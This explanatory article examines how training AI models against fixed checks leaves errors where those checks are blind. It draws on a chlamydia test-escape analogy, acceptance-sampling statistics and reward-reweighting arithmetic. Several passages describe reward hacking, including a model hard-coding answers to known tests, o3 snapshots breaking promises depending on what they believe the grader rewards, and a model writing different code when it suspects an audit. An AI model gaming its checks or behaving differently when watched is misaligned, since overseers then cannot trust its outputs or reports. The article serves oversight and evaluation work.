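# How training against a fixed check shifts AI errors to where the check is blind

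## Background: checks, training pressure and three kinds of error

Developers train AI models and choose among their outputs using checks, such as test suites that run a program, answer keys, scoring models and human raters. The check usually stays fixed while the model changes, and the errors that survive tend to be those the check misses. This can happen without any intention on the model's part. A bacterium in Sweden went through much the same process in the 2000s, and epidemiologists measured it county by county.

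### The Swedish chlamydia variant

In 2006, Swedish laboratories relied mainly on three companies' tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a bacterium that causes a common sexually transmitted infection. Each test copies a short stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to measure. The Abbott and Roche tests targeted the same small region of a plasmid, a loop of DNA separate from the chromosome, while the Becton Dickinson test targeted a different sequence on that plasmid. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) describes a variant that lacks 377 base pairs in the region targeted by the Abbott and Roche tests. People carrying this variant tested negative on both of those tests.

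Patients with an ordinary strain tested positive, took antibiotics and named recent partners for contact tracing, while those with the variant tested negative, went untreated and could pass it on. This removed the ordinary strains from circulation faster than the variant. Herrmann and colleagues analysed samples from 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007, using methods that detect both. The variant accounted for 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in the counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the counties that had used Becton Dickinson's.

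In counties that used the two blind tests, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% in the first half of 2004 to 6.7% in the first half of 2006, which looked like a fall in infections. The share stayed at about 7.8% where laboratories used the Becton Dickinson test. By one estimate, the blind tests missed around 8,000 cases in 2006. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts how an unexpected 25% drop in Halland County led two researchers to discover the problem by running specimens through a second test, aimed at a gene on the chromosome. Thirteen percent of the samples were positive only on that test.

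Laboratories then changed their methods. Reported cases across Sweden rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a Stockholm cohort study. Part of that rise was a backlog of infections that the old tests had missed. The variant declined. In two counties that had used Roche tests, its share fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015.

In 2008 it was not known whether the variant also had a biological advantage. Herrmann and colleagues thought its share in one county, Dalarna, might be too high for missed diagnoses alone to explain. A later review, *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), reports that it was no fitter than ordinary strains in the laboratory. The review attributes the spread to failed diagnosis together with an early foothold among people who transmitted the infection often. Failed diagnosis therefore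 explains a good deal of the spread, though not all of it, and this explanation doesn't require the bacterium to know about the tests.

### Checks and the errors they miss

A check, or grader, is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. Papers on code and mathematics often call it a verifier. A wrong output is a caught error if the check rejects it and a missed error if the check accepts it. The same papers call a missed error a false positive. The chlamydia results were false negatives because in medicine a "positive" means that the test found the disease. A blind spot is a class of errors that a check always or nearly always misses.

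The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, depends as much on the mix of errors as on the check itself. An Abbott or Roche test could find at most 80% of infections in a county where the variant made up 20% of them, but at most 36% where it made up 64%.

Checks on AI output have blind spots because they stand in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic tests of a piece of code) for working software. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per exercise, while an extended version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak test suite's errors don't average out like random noise, because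 a wrong program that passes three weak tests passes them every time.

### How reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection use a check

In reinforcement learning, the check is part of the training loop. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the check scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many tasks, for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces a wrong program that passes its tests as strongly as a correct one.

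Best-of-n selection is simpler. The developer draws n outputs for the same request, scores them all with the check, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this alongside rejection sampling, a similar method in which developers then train the model on the highest-scoring outputs. All of these methods apply optimization pressure, meaning that they favour outputs that score well on the check. The pressure grows with more training or a larger n.

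Training against an AI judge can raise a model's scores without making its answers more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the training to work on. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 76% to 88% correct, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to 9 to 13 percentage points. Zhou found the same effect in code and competition mathematics under best-of-n selection, which involves no training.

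### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. In the looser version now common, a measure that tracks a goal stops tracking it when people optimize for the measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen. Suppose a regulator keeps every candidate whose score clears a bar, and the score equals true quality plus random error. Candidates that clear a high bar tend to be good, but they also tend to have lucky errors, so their quality falls short of their scores (regressional Goodhart). A very high bar may also select candidates for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds (extremal Goodhart). Selection alone produces both failures, without any effort by the candidates. In causal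 failures, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own that knows about the measure and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection pressure, so the chlamydia variant is a failure that needs no adversary.

For some years researchers could treat AI training the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model trains against an imperfect scoring model. It left adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for it, and warned that its results might break down for models that were. The early cases that Rogero collects were likewise accidental. In one, a program controlling a boat in a racing game learned to score by circling to collect power-ups and never finished the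 race. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts such accidents with the behavior of recent language models, which often reason about how they will be evaluated before they take the shortcut.

### Random defects, selected defects and strategic deviations

A small coding task can show the difference between errors that selection leaves behind and errors that depend on a model's beliefs. A developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and grades the function with three tests. All three happen to use lists of odd length, where the median is the middle number. For a list of even length, the function should average the two middle numbers, but no test covers that case.

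A random defect is an error whose chance of being missed does not depend on how the model was trained. For example, the model occasionally types a wrong index or variable name, and this can happen on any line. The tests catch the error if it is in the code for odd-length lists but miss it if it is in the code for even-length lists. Training against a different check would not change the share of these errors that the tests miss.

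A selected defect is an error that survives or spreads because the training check accepted it. Suppose some of the model's early attempts sort the list and return the element in the middle. They are wrong on every list of even length but pass every test. Training therefore creates no pressure to remove the habit and may strengthen it. This can happen even if the model has no representation of the tests. The error can also exist before selection begins, as the deletion in the chlamydia plasmid did. Zhang found that base models already produced the wrong outputs before any training against the weak tests that later rewarded them.

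A strategic deviation is a wrong output that depends on what the model believes about the check. Here the model infers that the three tests are probably the only ones, and writes a function that returns stored answers for those three inputs. If it had expected more tests, it would have written a function that computes the median. If the developer adds tests without the model's knowledge, the new tests will catch the stored answers, but the model will keep trying this approach until its belief changes.

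Two changes that the developer could make pull the three apart.

| Kind of error | In the median task | Developer retrains against tests that include even-length lists | Model comes to believe that unseen tests will run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random defect | A slip on any line | About as common as before | About as common as before |
| Selected defect | Always returns the middle element | Mostly disappears | Stays |
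| Strategic deviation | Stored answers for three known inputs | Depends on what the model believes about the new tests | Gives way to a real median |

The code alone does not always show which kind of error it contains. Stored answers look like cheating, but a model that was rewarded for them often enough might write them out of habit, whatever it believed about further tests, and they would then be a selected defect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, and they note that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. They are wary of relying on the model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning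 it, and its written reasoning often does not match what it then does.

One model can make all three kinds of error, sometimes in the same program, and the mix can change with the setting. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that follows rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

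Selection can also produce a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The middle-element habit earns reward on one exercise with weak tests, but this strategy earns it on nearly every task that has a grader, so reinforcement learning tends to favour it once a model is capable of it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of this in successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model. They led some copies of each snapshot to believe that the grader rewarded honesty and others to believe that it rewarded finishing the task, then measured how often each copy broke a promise in order to finish. The rates under the two beliefs differed by 16 percentage points in an early snapshot and 78 in a late one. The snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released, but they show that a model's sensitivity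 to what it believes the grader rewards can grow while developers are training only for capability.

### What a pass reveals about the remaining errors

A person who receives checked output must usually judge from a record of passes how many errors remain. Suppose the median function has passed all three tests. If the model's errors are random defects, the tests' detection rate on earlier slips still applies, and ordinary sampling arithmetic can be used to estimate the remaining errors from the inspection record. If they are selected defects, that rate is too high, because training has already removed many of the errors that the tests could catch. The remaining errors are mostly in the even-length cases, and running the same three tests a thousand more times would not find them. A single run of a held-out check, one not used in training or selection, might find them at once, much as the second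 chlamydia test did in Halland. With strategic deviations, even a clean result from the held-out check applies only to the model's behaviour under the beliefs it had at the time, and a model that suspected an audit may write different code when it thinks nobody will look.

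## What a clean sample proves, and what it assumes

Long before AI developers, factories had to estimate unseen defects from the parts that passed inspection. In the 1920s, statisticians at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling, which lets a buyer judge a batch of parts by inspecting only a sample. The arithmetic holds even if a hostile producer chose where to hide the defects, but it assumes the inspector can recognise any defect in the sample.

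### Acceptance sampling

An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, known as a lot, and counts the defective pieces. If the count is within a fixed limit, the buyer accepts the lot. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) uses probability theory to give the buyer a chosen level of protection with as little inspection as possible. The buyer sets the largest share of defects it will tolerate in a lot, and how much risk it will take of accepting a lot that bad.

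*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) includes an example with a lot of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% and a risk of 10%. One plan that meets both requirements is to inspect 75 pieces and accept the lot only if all are sound. If a share p of the lot is defective, n randomly drawn pieces are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.10 when p is 0.03 and n is 75. This formula treats the lot as very large. In a small lot, each sound piece the inspector removes slightly raises the share of defects among the rest, so the true chance of a clean sample is a little lower.

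The size of the lot hardly matters otherwise. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, a sample of 20 from a lot that is 5% defective is clean 35.5% of the time if the lot holds 1,000 pieces and 35.8% of the time if the lot is infinite. Many factories used to inspect a fixed percentage of each lot, which gives uneven protection. With 10% samples and no defects allowed, a lot that is 4% defective passes 81% of the time if it holds 50 pieces and less than 2% of the time if it holds 1,000.

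### The rule of three

Acceptance sampling was designed to decide whether to accept a lot, and NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* warns that estimating the lot's quality is not its main purpose. Someone who wants to know how many errors could remain has to work backwards from a clean sample to find which defect rates would have made it unlikely.

By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. If the defect rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn items are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the defect rate after n clean items, known as the rule of three. For 300 clean items the bound is 1%. If 1% or more of the items were defective, a sample of 300 would come up clean at most about one time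 in twenty. A developer who draws those 300 from 100,000 functions could still have close to 1,000 wrong ones.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a standard set of 520 prompts for such tests, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes 299 clean results. But it can barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because 520 clean results are 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower.

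Several authors now propose sampling plans for AI output or for the labelled data used to train and test models. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* suggests that software teams treat a batch of work, such as one week's routine updates from a single AI workflow, as a lot. The team would decide in advance what defect rate it would accept, then inspect a random sample. If the sample contained too many defects, people would review the whole lot and audit the workflow's recent output. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling for labelled data and finds that it can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate directly.

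*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling pieces of research at AI laboratories and questioning the staff responsible, to find out whether any human understands the work. If staff would fail 5% of these audits, auditors need 45 audits for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, and 90 for a 99% chance.

### Why hiding the defects does not help

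Suppose an adversary has placed 100 wrong functions among 10,000, perhaps all in one obscure module or scattered through the files that reviewers find dullest. An auditor then draws 300 functions at random from the complete list. Every set of 300 is equally likely, so the chance of missing all the wrong functions depends only on how many there are, and here it is just under 5%.

The adversary must commit to an arrangement before the draw and must be unable to predict which cases will be drawn. The auditor must also audit every case drawn, because if the auditor skipped the awkward ones, somebody could anticipate the sample. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a planned audit when the risk looks low, but not one that was randomly selected.

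Reviewers who choose what to inspect give up this protection. As tianpan.co points out, teams tend to review large changes and familiar code, while defects get through in small configuration changes and documents that nobody owns. Software that flags likely errors is a good way to find them, but Klie and colleagues advise against basing an estimate on the flagged items, because they are not typical of the rest.

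Random selection also removes the need for the common assumption, made by Bodkin and colleagues, that failures are independent of one another. If auditors draw individual items uniformly from a complete list, the bound holds even when all the failures come from one team. Clustering matters when the items are sampled in groups. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn mathematics problems into small programs that generate new versions of each problem and compute the answers. Experts checked 209 new versions and found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the 209 versions came from only 149 programs, and a bug in one program can spoil every version it generates. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%.

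Nuclear inspectors routinely use random sampling against a possible adversary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state has secretly removed material from its declared stocks. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes how the agency chooses its sample sizes. The agency calculates the chance of finding at least one defective item if the state has tampered with enough items to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

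The state can still choose whether to empty a few containers or take a little from each of many. In the second case, a random sample will almost certainly include tampered containers, but the inspector's instruments may not detect the loss. The quick instruments have an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, according to the trade publication NEI Magazine, so finding small losses takes laboratory analysis accurate to between 0.1% and 1%. An inspector with only the quick instruments could draw a properly random sample and still report it clean when material is missing.

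### When the inspector misses defects

Dodge and Romig explicitly assumed that the inspection "itself never overlooks a defect", and later standards mostly kept this assumption. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, review work showing that even modest inspection errors make a plan accept bad lots and reject good ones more often than its designers calculated.

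If the inspector catches only a share d of the defects, a randomly drawn item is both defective and caught with probability p × d. The chance that n items all appear clean is (1 − pd)^n, so the upper bound on p becomes about 3/(nd).

| Detection rate (d) | Upper bound after 300 clean items | Clean items needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 0.75 | 1.3% | 400 |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 600 |
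| 0.25 | 4.0% | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6,000 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

An inspector who misses a quarter of the defects does little damage to the estimated defect rate. If the inspector misses 95% of them, an estimate of 1% corresponds to an actual rate of 20%, yet the inspection record looks the same in both cases. Kaur makes the equivalent point about safety tests, where the bound applies only to harm as the scoring rule defines it. If the rule overlooks borderline answers, the bound leaves out any harm in them.

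*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents find studies of human-AI collaboration and extract their results. Another AI agent re-examined a random sample of 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain a mistake if that auditor catches every one it checks (d = 1), and up to about 19% if it catches half (d = 0.5).

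A single test case can change the detection rate substantially. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines programs that language models repaired after a change in a software library. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, a check using one typical input accepted 51.7% of the wrong programs that ran cleanly on that input. Adding one edge-case input cut this to 11.4%. For these errors, d rose from 0.48 to 0.89, so the bound after 300 clean programs would fall from 2.1% to 1.1%.

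Guidance in other fields that rely on clean samples explicitly addresses how well the check detects problems. The FAO standard for inspecting traded plants lists "efficacy of detection" among the parameters of a sampling plan, along with sample size and confidence level. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion from a report that there were none.

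### Old detection rates and changed processes

The d in the formula is the inspector's detection rate on the defects in this lot, but people have usually measured it only on earlier lots. A developer who measured d at 0.75 on last year's errors and uses that figure for this year's output assumes that the mix of errors has stayed the same. The mix of strains shifted under the Swedish chlamydia tests, and training against a check tends to shift the mix of errors too.

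The defect rate may also change. Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to form each lot from pieces produced under essentially the same conditions, and not to combine batches that differed in materials or methods. A random sample supports a bound for the list the inspector drew it from. Applying that bound to next month's output or to a new version of the model requires a further assumption that the sample cannot test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives risk limits for AI agents from clean test records, states that its certificates depend on such assumptions and that audits do not check them.

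The mathematics problems of Cheng and colleagues show that a clean result on one task may not carry over to the next. The 209 clean items kept the original calculation and changed the numbers and wording. When the same language model changed the calculation to make the problems harder, experts at first accepted only 1,733 of 2,299, or 75.4%. For the easier task, the developers could require each program to reproduce the known answer to the original problem, but the harder problems had no known answer to check against.

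### Checks that share a blind spot

Developers often put several imperfect checks in a row. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of errors. If they miss independently, all three miss a given error with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Of 2,000 wrong outputs, two would get through.

Now suppose that the three checks share a blind spot containing 5% of the errors. Each check still misses 10% of errors overall, made up of that 5% and about one in nineteen of the rest. All three miss every error in the blind spot and about 0.015% of the errors outside it. Together they miss 5.01% of errors, so about 100 of the 2,000 wrong outputs get through, which is fifty times the first estimate. A fourth check with the same blind spot would catch almost none of them.

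Measured separately, each check misses 10% of errors whether or not the two share a blind spot, so separate measurements cannot reveal the problem. The developer has to run the second check on known errors that the first one missed. The second check misses 10% of these errors if the checks are independent, but 53% in the example with the shared blind spot.

Maisano and colleagues model several inspectors who examine the same pieces, each with their own error rate and unaware of the others' verdicts. Hiding the verdicts stops inspectors from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason, such as shared training or a defect that is hard for anyone to see.

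Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case of checkers that are not independent. *Accepted but Wrong* had a language model audit the assertions that each repaired program had to satisfy. Two audits, run without access to each other's results, agreed on 91% of items. One frequent objection was that an assertion demanded more than the task required. Three human reviewers examined a sample that included 11 of these objections and upheld none. One reviewer had helped write the tasks, so the humans were not fully independent either, but the high agreement between the audits clearly did not guarantee that they were right. The rejected objections were false alarms rather than missed errors, but a shared habit of judgment can produce both. *AutoAnalysis* used an auditor from a different company's model family than the agents it was checking. This is a reasonable precaution, though models from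 different companies may still share blind spots.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

The obvious way to measure d is to plant errors and count how many the inspector finds. The count is a sample, so it only estimates d. By the rule of three, an inspector who finds all 30 planted errors has a detection rate of at least about 90%, at 95% confidence.

That figure applies to errors like the planted ones. The median function from the earlier example has three tests, all on lists of odd length. A developer might plant 100 typing slips and find that the tests catch 75. With d at 0.75, 300 clean functions would give a bound of 1.3%. But if the model's real mistakes all concern lists of even length, the tests catch none of them, so d is zero and there is no bound. The developer is also likely to plant mistakes that come easily to mind, and someone has probably already written tests for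 those.

Cheng and colleagues used something close to planted errors when they screened their harder problems. For each problem, an AI judge assessed five proposed answers: two were the program's own answer, and three were that answer with a small numerical change. The problem passed if the judge got at least four of the five right. On 50 trial items with human verdicts, this rule wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected three. After this screening, the experts accepted only 75.4% of the harder problems.

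The harder problems differed from the trial items, so the judge was likely to lose some accuracy. The faults also differed from the planted ones. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, some questions had two possible readings, and some combinations of numbers removed the intended difficulty. A judge that is very good at noticing that 468 should have been 470 can still overlook a question with two readings.

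## How training moves errors into a check's blind spots

Training a model against a check lowers the check's detection rate, even if the check stays the same. The size of the drop follows from a standard formula for how training changes the probability of each output. The worked examples below use invented round numbers to show the arithmetic.

### The reweighting formula

Developers who train a model against a check want high scores, but they also want the model to stay close to the base model, which already writes sensible text. A common way to combine the two aims is to maximise

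average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model and π is the trained one. For a given prompt, π₀(y) and π(y) are their probabilities of producing the output y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a small β means strong optimization pressure.

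If r(y) is the check's score for y, the best possible π is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

Giving a little more probability to one output y raises the average score in proportion to r(y) and the penalty in proportion to β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). If the gain in score minus the added penalty were larger for one output than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would improve the total. At the optimum this difference must therefore be the same for every output, so log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for each prompt separately. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as updating a starting belief (the base model) on evidence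 (the score).

With a pass/fail check, r(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then multiplies the probability of every passing output, right or wrong, by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to every failing one.

### One prompt

Suppose 60% of the base model's answers to a coding prompt are correct, 30% are errors the check catches, and 10% are errors it misses. If exp(1/β) is 10, training multiplies the weights of correct answers and missed errors by 10 and leaves the weight of caught errors unchanged. The weights become 6 for correct answers, 1 for missed errors and 0.3 for caught errors. Dividing each by their sum, 7.3, gives 82.2% correct answers, 13.7% missed errors and 4.1% caught errors.

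The training cut total errors from 40% to 17.8%, but most of the errors it removed were ones the check could catch, so the detection rate fell from 75% to 23%. An auditor who runs the same check on the trained model sees 4.1% of outputs fail. If the auditor still assumes that the check catches 75% of errors, they will estimate an error rate of 5.5% (4.1% ÷ 0.75), less than a third of the true 17.8%.

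| exp(1/β) | Correct | Caught errors | Missed errors | All errors | Detection rate | Auditor's estimate of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 17.8% | 23% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 85.3% | 0.4% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.7% | 0.04% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

With more pressure the true error rate levels off at about one in seven, while the auditor's estimate keeps falling towards zero.

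A developer who knows the pass rate before and after training can correct for this. Training multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β) and divides the odds of catching an error by the same number. In the example, the pass rate rises from 70% to 95.9%, so the odds of passing rise tenfold, from 2.33 to 23.3. The odds that the check catches an error therefore fall tenfold, from 3 to 0.3, a detection rate of 23%. The correction is exact only for a single prompt and a model that has reached the optimum.

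On this prompt, 14.3% of the base model's accepted outputs are wrong (10 for every 60 correct). Training multiplies the probabilities of the correct and wrong accepted outputs by the same factor, so this share stays the same however strong the pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the general result that, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches a "filtered model", which is the base model restricted to outputs that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A developer could get the same outputs from the base model by sampling it repeatedly until an output passes.

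Best-of-n selection has a similar effect without any training. If the developer draws three outputs for this prompt and keeps one that passes, all three fail only 2.7% of the time. Missed errors then make up 13.9% of the kept outputs, and the detection rate is 16%, lower than after the training with exp(1/β) = 10. Best-of-n also resembles training when the check gives graded scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average score any method can reach for a given KL, and finds that best-of-n comes close to it in experiments.

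### Why a consistent blind spot matters

The detection rate falls because the check misses the same errors every time. If the check instead accepted each wrong output independently at random, with probability 25%, it would still catch 75% of errors, but every wrong output would have the same average score, 0.25, so no kind of mistake would be more likely to pass than another. The formula then gives an error rate after training of 10.6% when exp(1/β) is 10 and 2.1% when it is 100. The detection rate stays at 75%, so the auditor's estimate would be right.

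*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks in training, reaches a matching conclusion from experiments. Random errors in a check mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger are more damaging, and can ruin a training run even if they are rare at the start.

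### Many prompts

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can rise across a mix of prompts even when it stays the same for each prompt. Suppose the model receives two prompts equally often. On the easy prompt, the check accepts 91 of every 100 outputs from the base model, and 1 of those 91 is wrong. On the hard prompt, it accepts 10 of every 100, and 5 of those 10 are wrong.

| | Accepted before training | Wrong share of accepted, before | Wrong share of accepted, once every output passes |
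|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 91% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Hard prompt | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Both together | 50.5% | 5.9% | 25.5% |

Before training, the easy prompt supplies 91 of every 101 accepted outputs, so the overall error rate among accepted outputs is close to that prompt's low rate. After training, every output passes, and the hard prompt supplies half of them. The model has again improved, with its total error rate falling from 52.5% to 25.5%. But for a user who sees only accepted outputs, the share with errors has risen from about one in seventeen to one in four.

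Some prompts are too hard for the base model to ever answer correctly. If it occasionally gives a wrong answer that passes the check, training can only replace errors the check catches with errors it misses. This may partly explain the result of Zhou's arithmetic experiment, where the AI judge passed a larger share of answers but accuracy did not rise.

A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also reinforces passing outputs most strongly on difficult prompts. It draws a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If nine of ten outputs pass on the easy prompt, each pass gets a boost of 0.33. If one of ten passes on the hard prompt, that output gets a boost of 3, nine times as much, even though in this example it is as likely to be wrong as right. Gupta and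 Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong outputs.

### Filtering and learned exploitation

These are all examples of filtering, in which training only changes how often the model gives answers it already gave to the same prompt. A model can also learn a general way of passing the check and apply it to prompts where the base model hardly ever used it, which is learned exploitation. In the earlier median example, filtering would make the model return the middle element, which it already sometimes did, more often on that exercise. A model would be exploiting the check if it learned from hundreds of exercises to store the answers to visible tests and then did so on new exercises.

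The formula treats each prompt separately, so it cannot produce exploitation. Real training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps on one prompt can spread to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts in the literature of wrong answers that pass the check, one in which the trained model inherits them from the base model and another in which training amplifies them. The paper notes that the mathematics predicts inheritance, but that real runs need not match that prediction because developers often train with little or no KL penalty.

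Exploitation can do far more harm than filtering while changing the pass rate only a little. Suppose that, in the single-prompt example, lessons from other prompts triple the weight of the missed errors, on top of the factor of 10.

| | Pass rate | All errors | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 40% | 14.3% |
| After filtering | 95.9% | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| After filtering and exploitation | 96.8% | 35.5% | 33.3% |

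The pass rate rises by less than one point and the error rate doubles. To test whether filtering is enough to explain the result, a developer can apply a held-out check to accepted outputs from the same prompts before and after training. Filtering is enough if the share of accepted outputs that are wrong stays the same on each prompt, but not if that share rises on individual prompts. A rise in the share pooled across all prompts is weaker evidence, because hard prompts entering the mixture can cause it.

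A fall in correct answers is another sign that training has done more than filter, because filtering never makes correct answers less common on any prompt, provided the check accepts them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calculates when training raises the pass rate while lowering correctness, and treats this combination as the signature of reward hacking. Some experiments with planted grader faults have driven correct answers almost to zero. Zhang's results with weak Python test suites look more like filtering, since the base models already made the same mistakes.

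The filtered model may also be too intricate for the trained model to represent. Strong training pressure then tends to concentrate the trained model's outputs on a few that pass. Dymetman shows this in a toy model with 27 possible outputs, nine of which pass. The trained model gives more than 99% of its probability to a single passing output. If that happened on the prompt where 14.3% of accepted outputs are wrong, that share could end up near zero or near 100%, depending on whether the favored output was correct.

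### Graded scores and overoptimization

A scoring model gives graded scores, so a wrong output can score higher than a correct one, whereas under a pass/fail check it can at best tie. Suppose the base model gives good answers 60% of the time, poor ones 39.9%, and long, padded, useless ones 0.1%, and the scoring model gives them 1, 0 and 2 respectively. Training with exp(1/β) at 10 raises the share of good answers to 92.3%. The share falls to 85.2% at 100 and 37.5% at 1,000, where padded answers make up 62.5%, even though the average score keeps rising.

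*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured curves of this shape in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgments are expensive, a scoring model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" score in their place. The researchers trained smaller scoring models on its preference labels, then optimized a language model against them. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

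If d is the square root of the KL between the optimized model and the starting model, the gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n selection: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger scoring models had a smaller b, so the loss set in later. The size of the model being optimized had little effect on where the gold score peaked. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL.

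The paper attributes the early shortfall between the two scores mainly to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for high scores favours lucky errors as well as quality. This alone cannot explain the later fall, because if the error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. The fall probably comes from extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes outputs beyond the range on which the scoring model was trained. The experiment also left out errors that come from the gap between what human raters prefer and what people actually want.

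*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model, though some other simple curves fitted about as well. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

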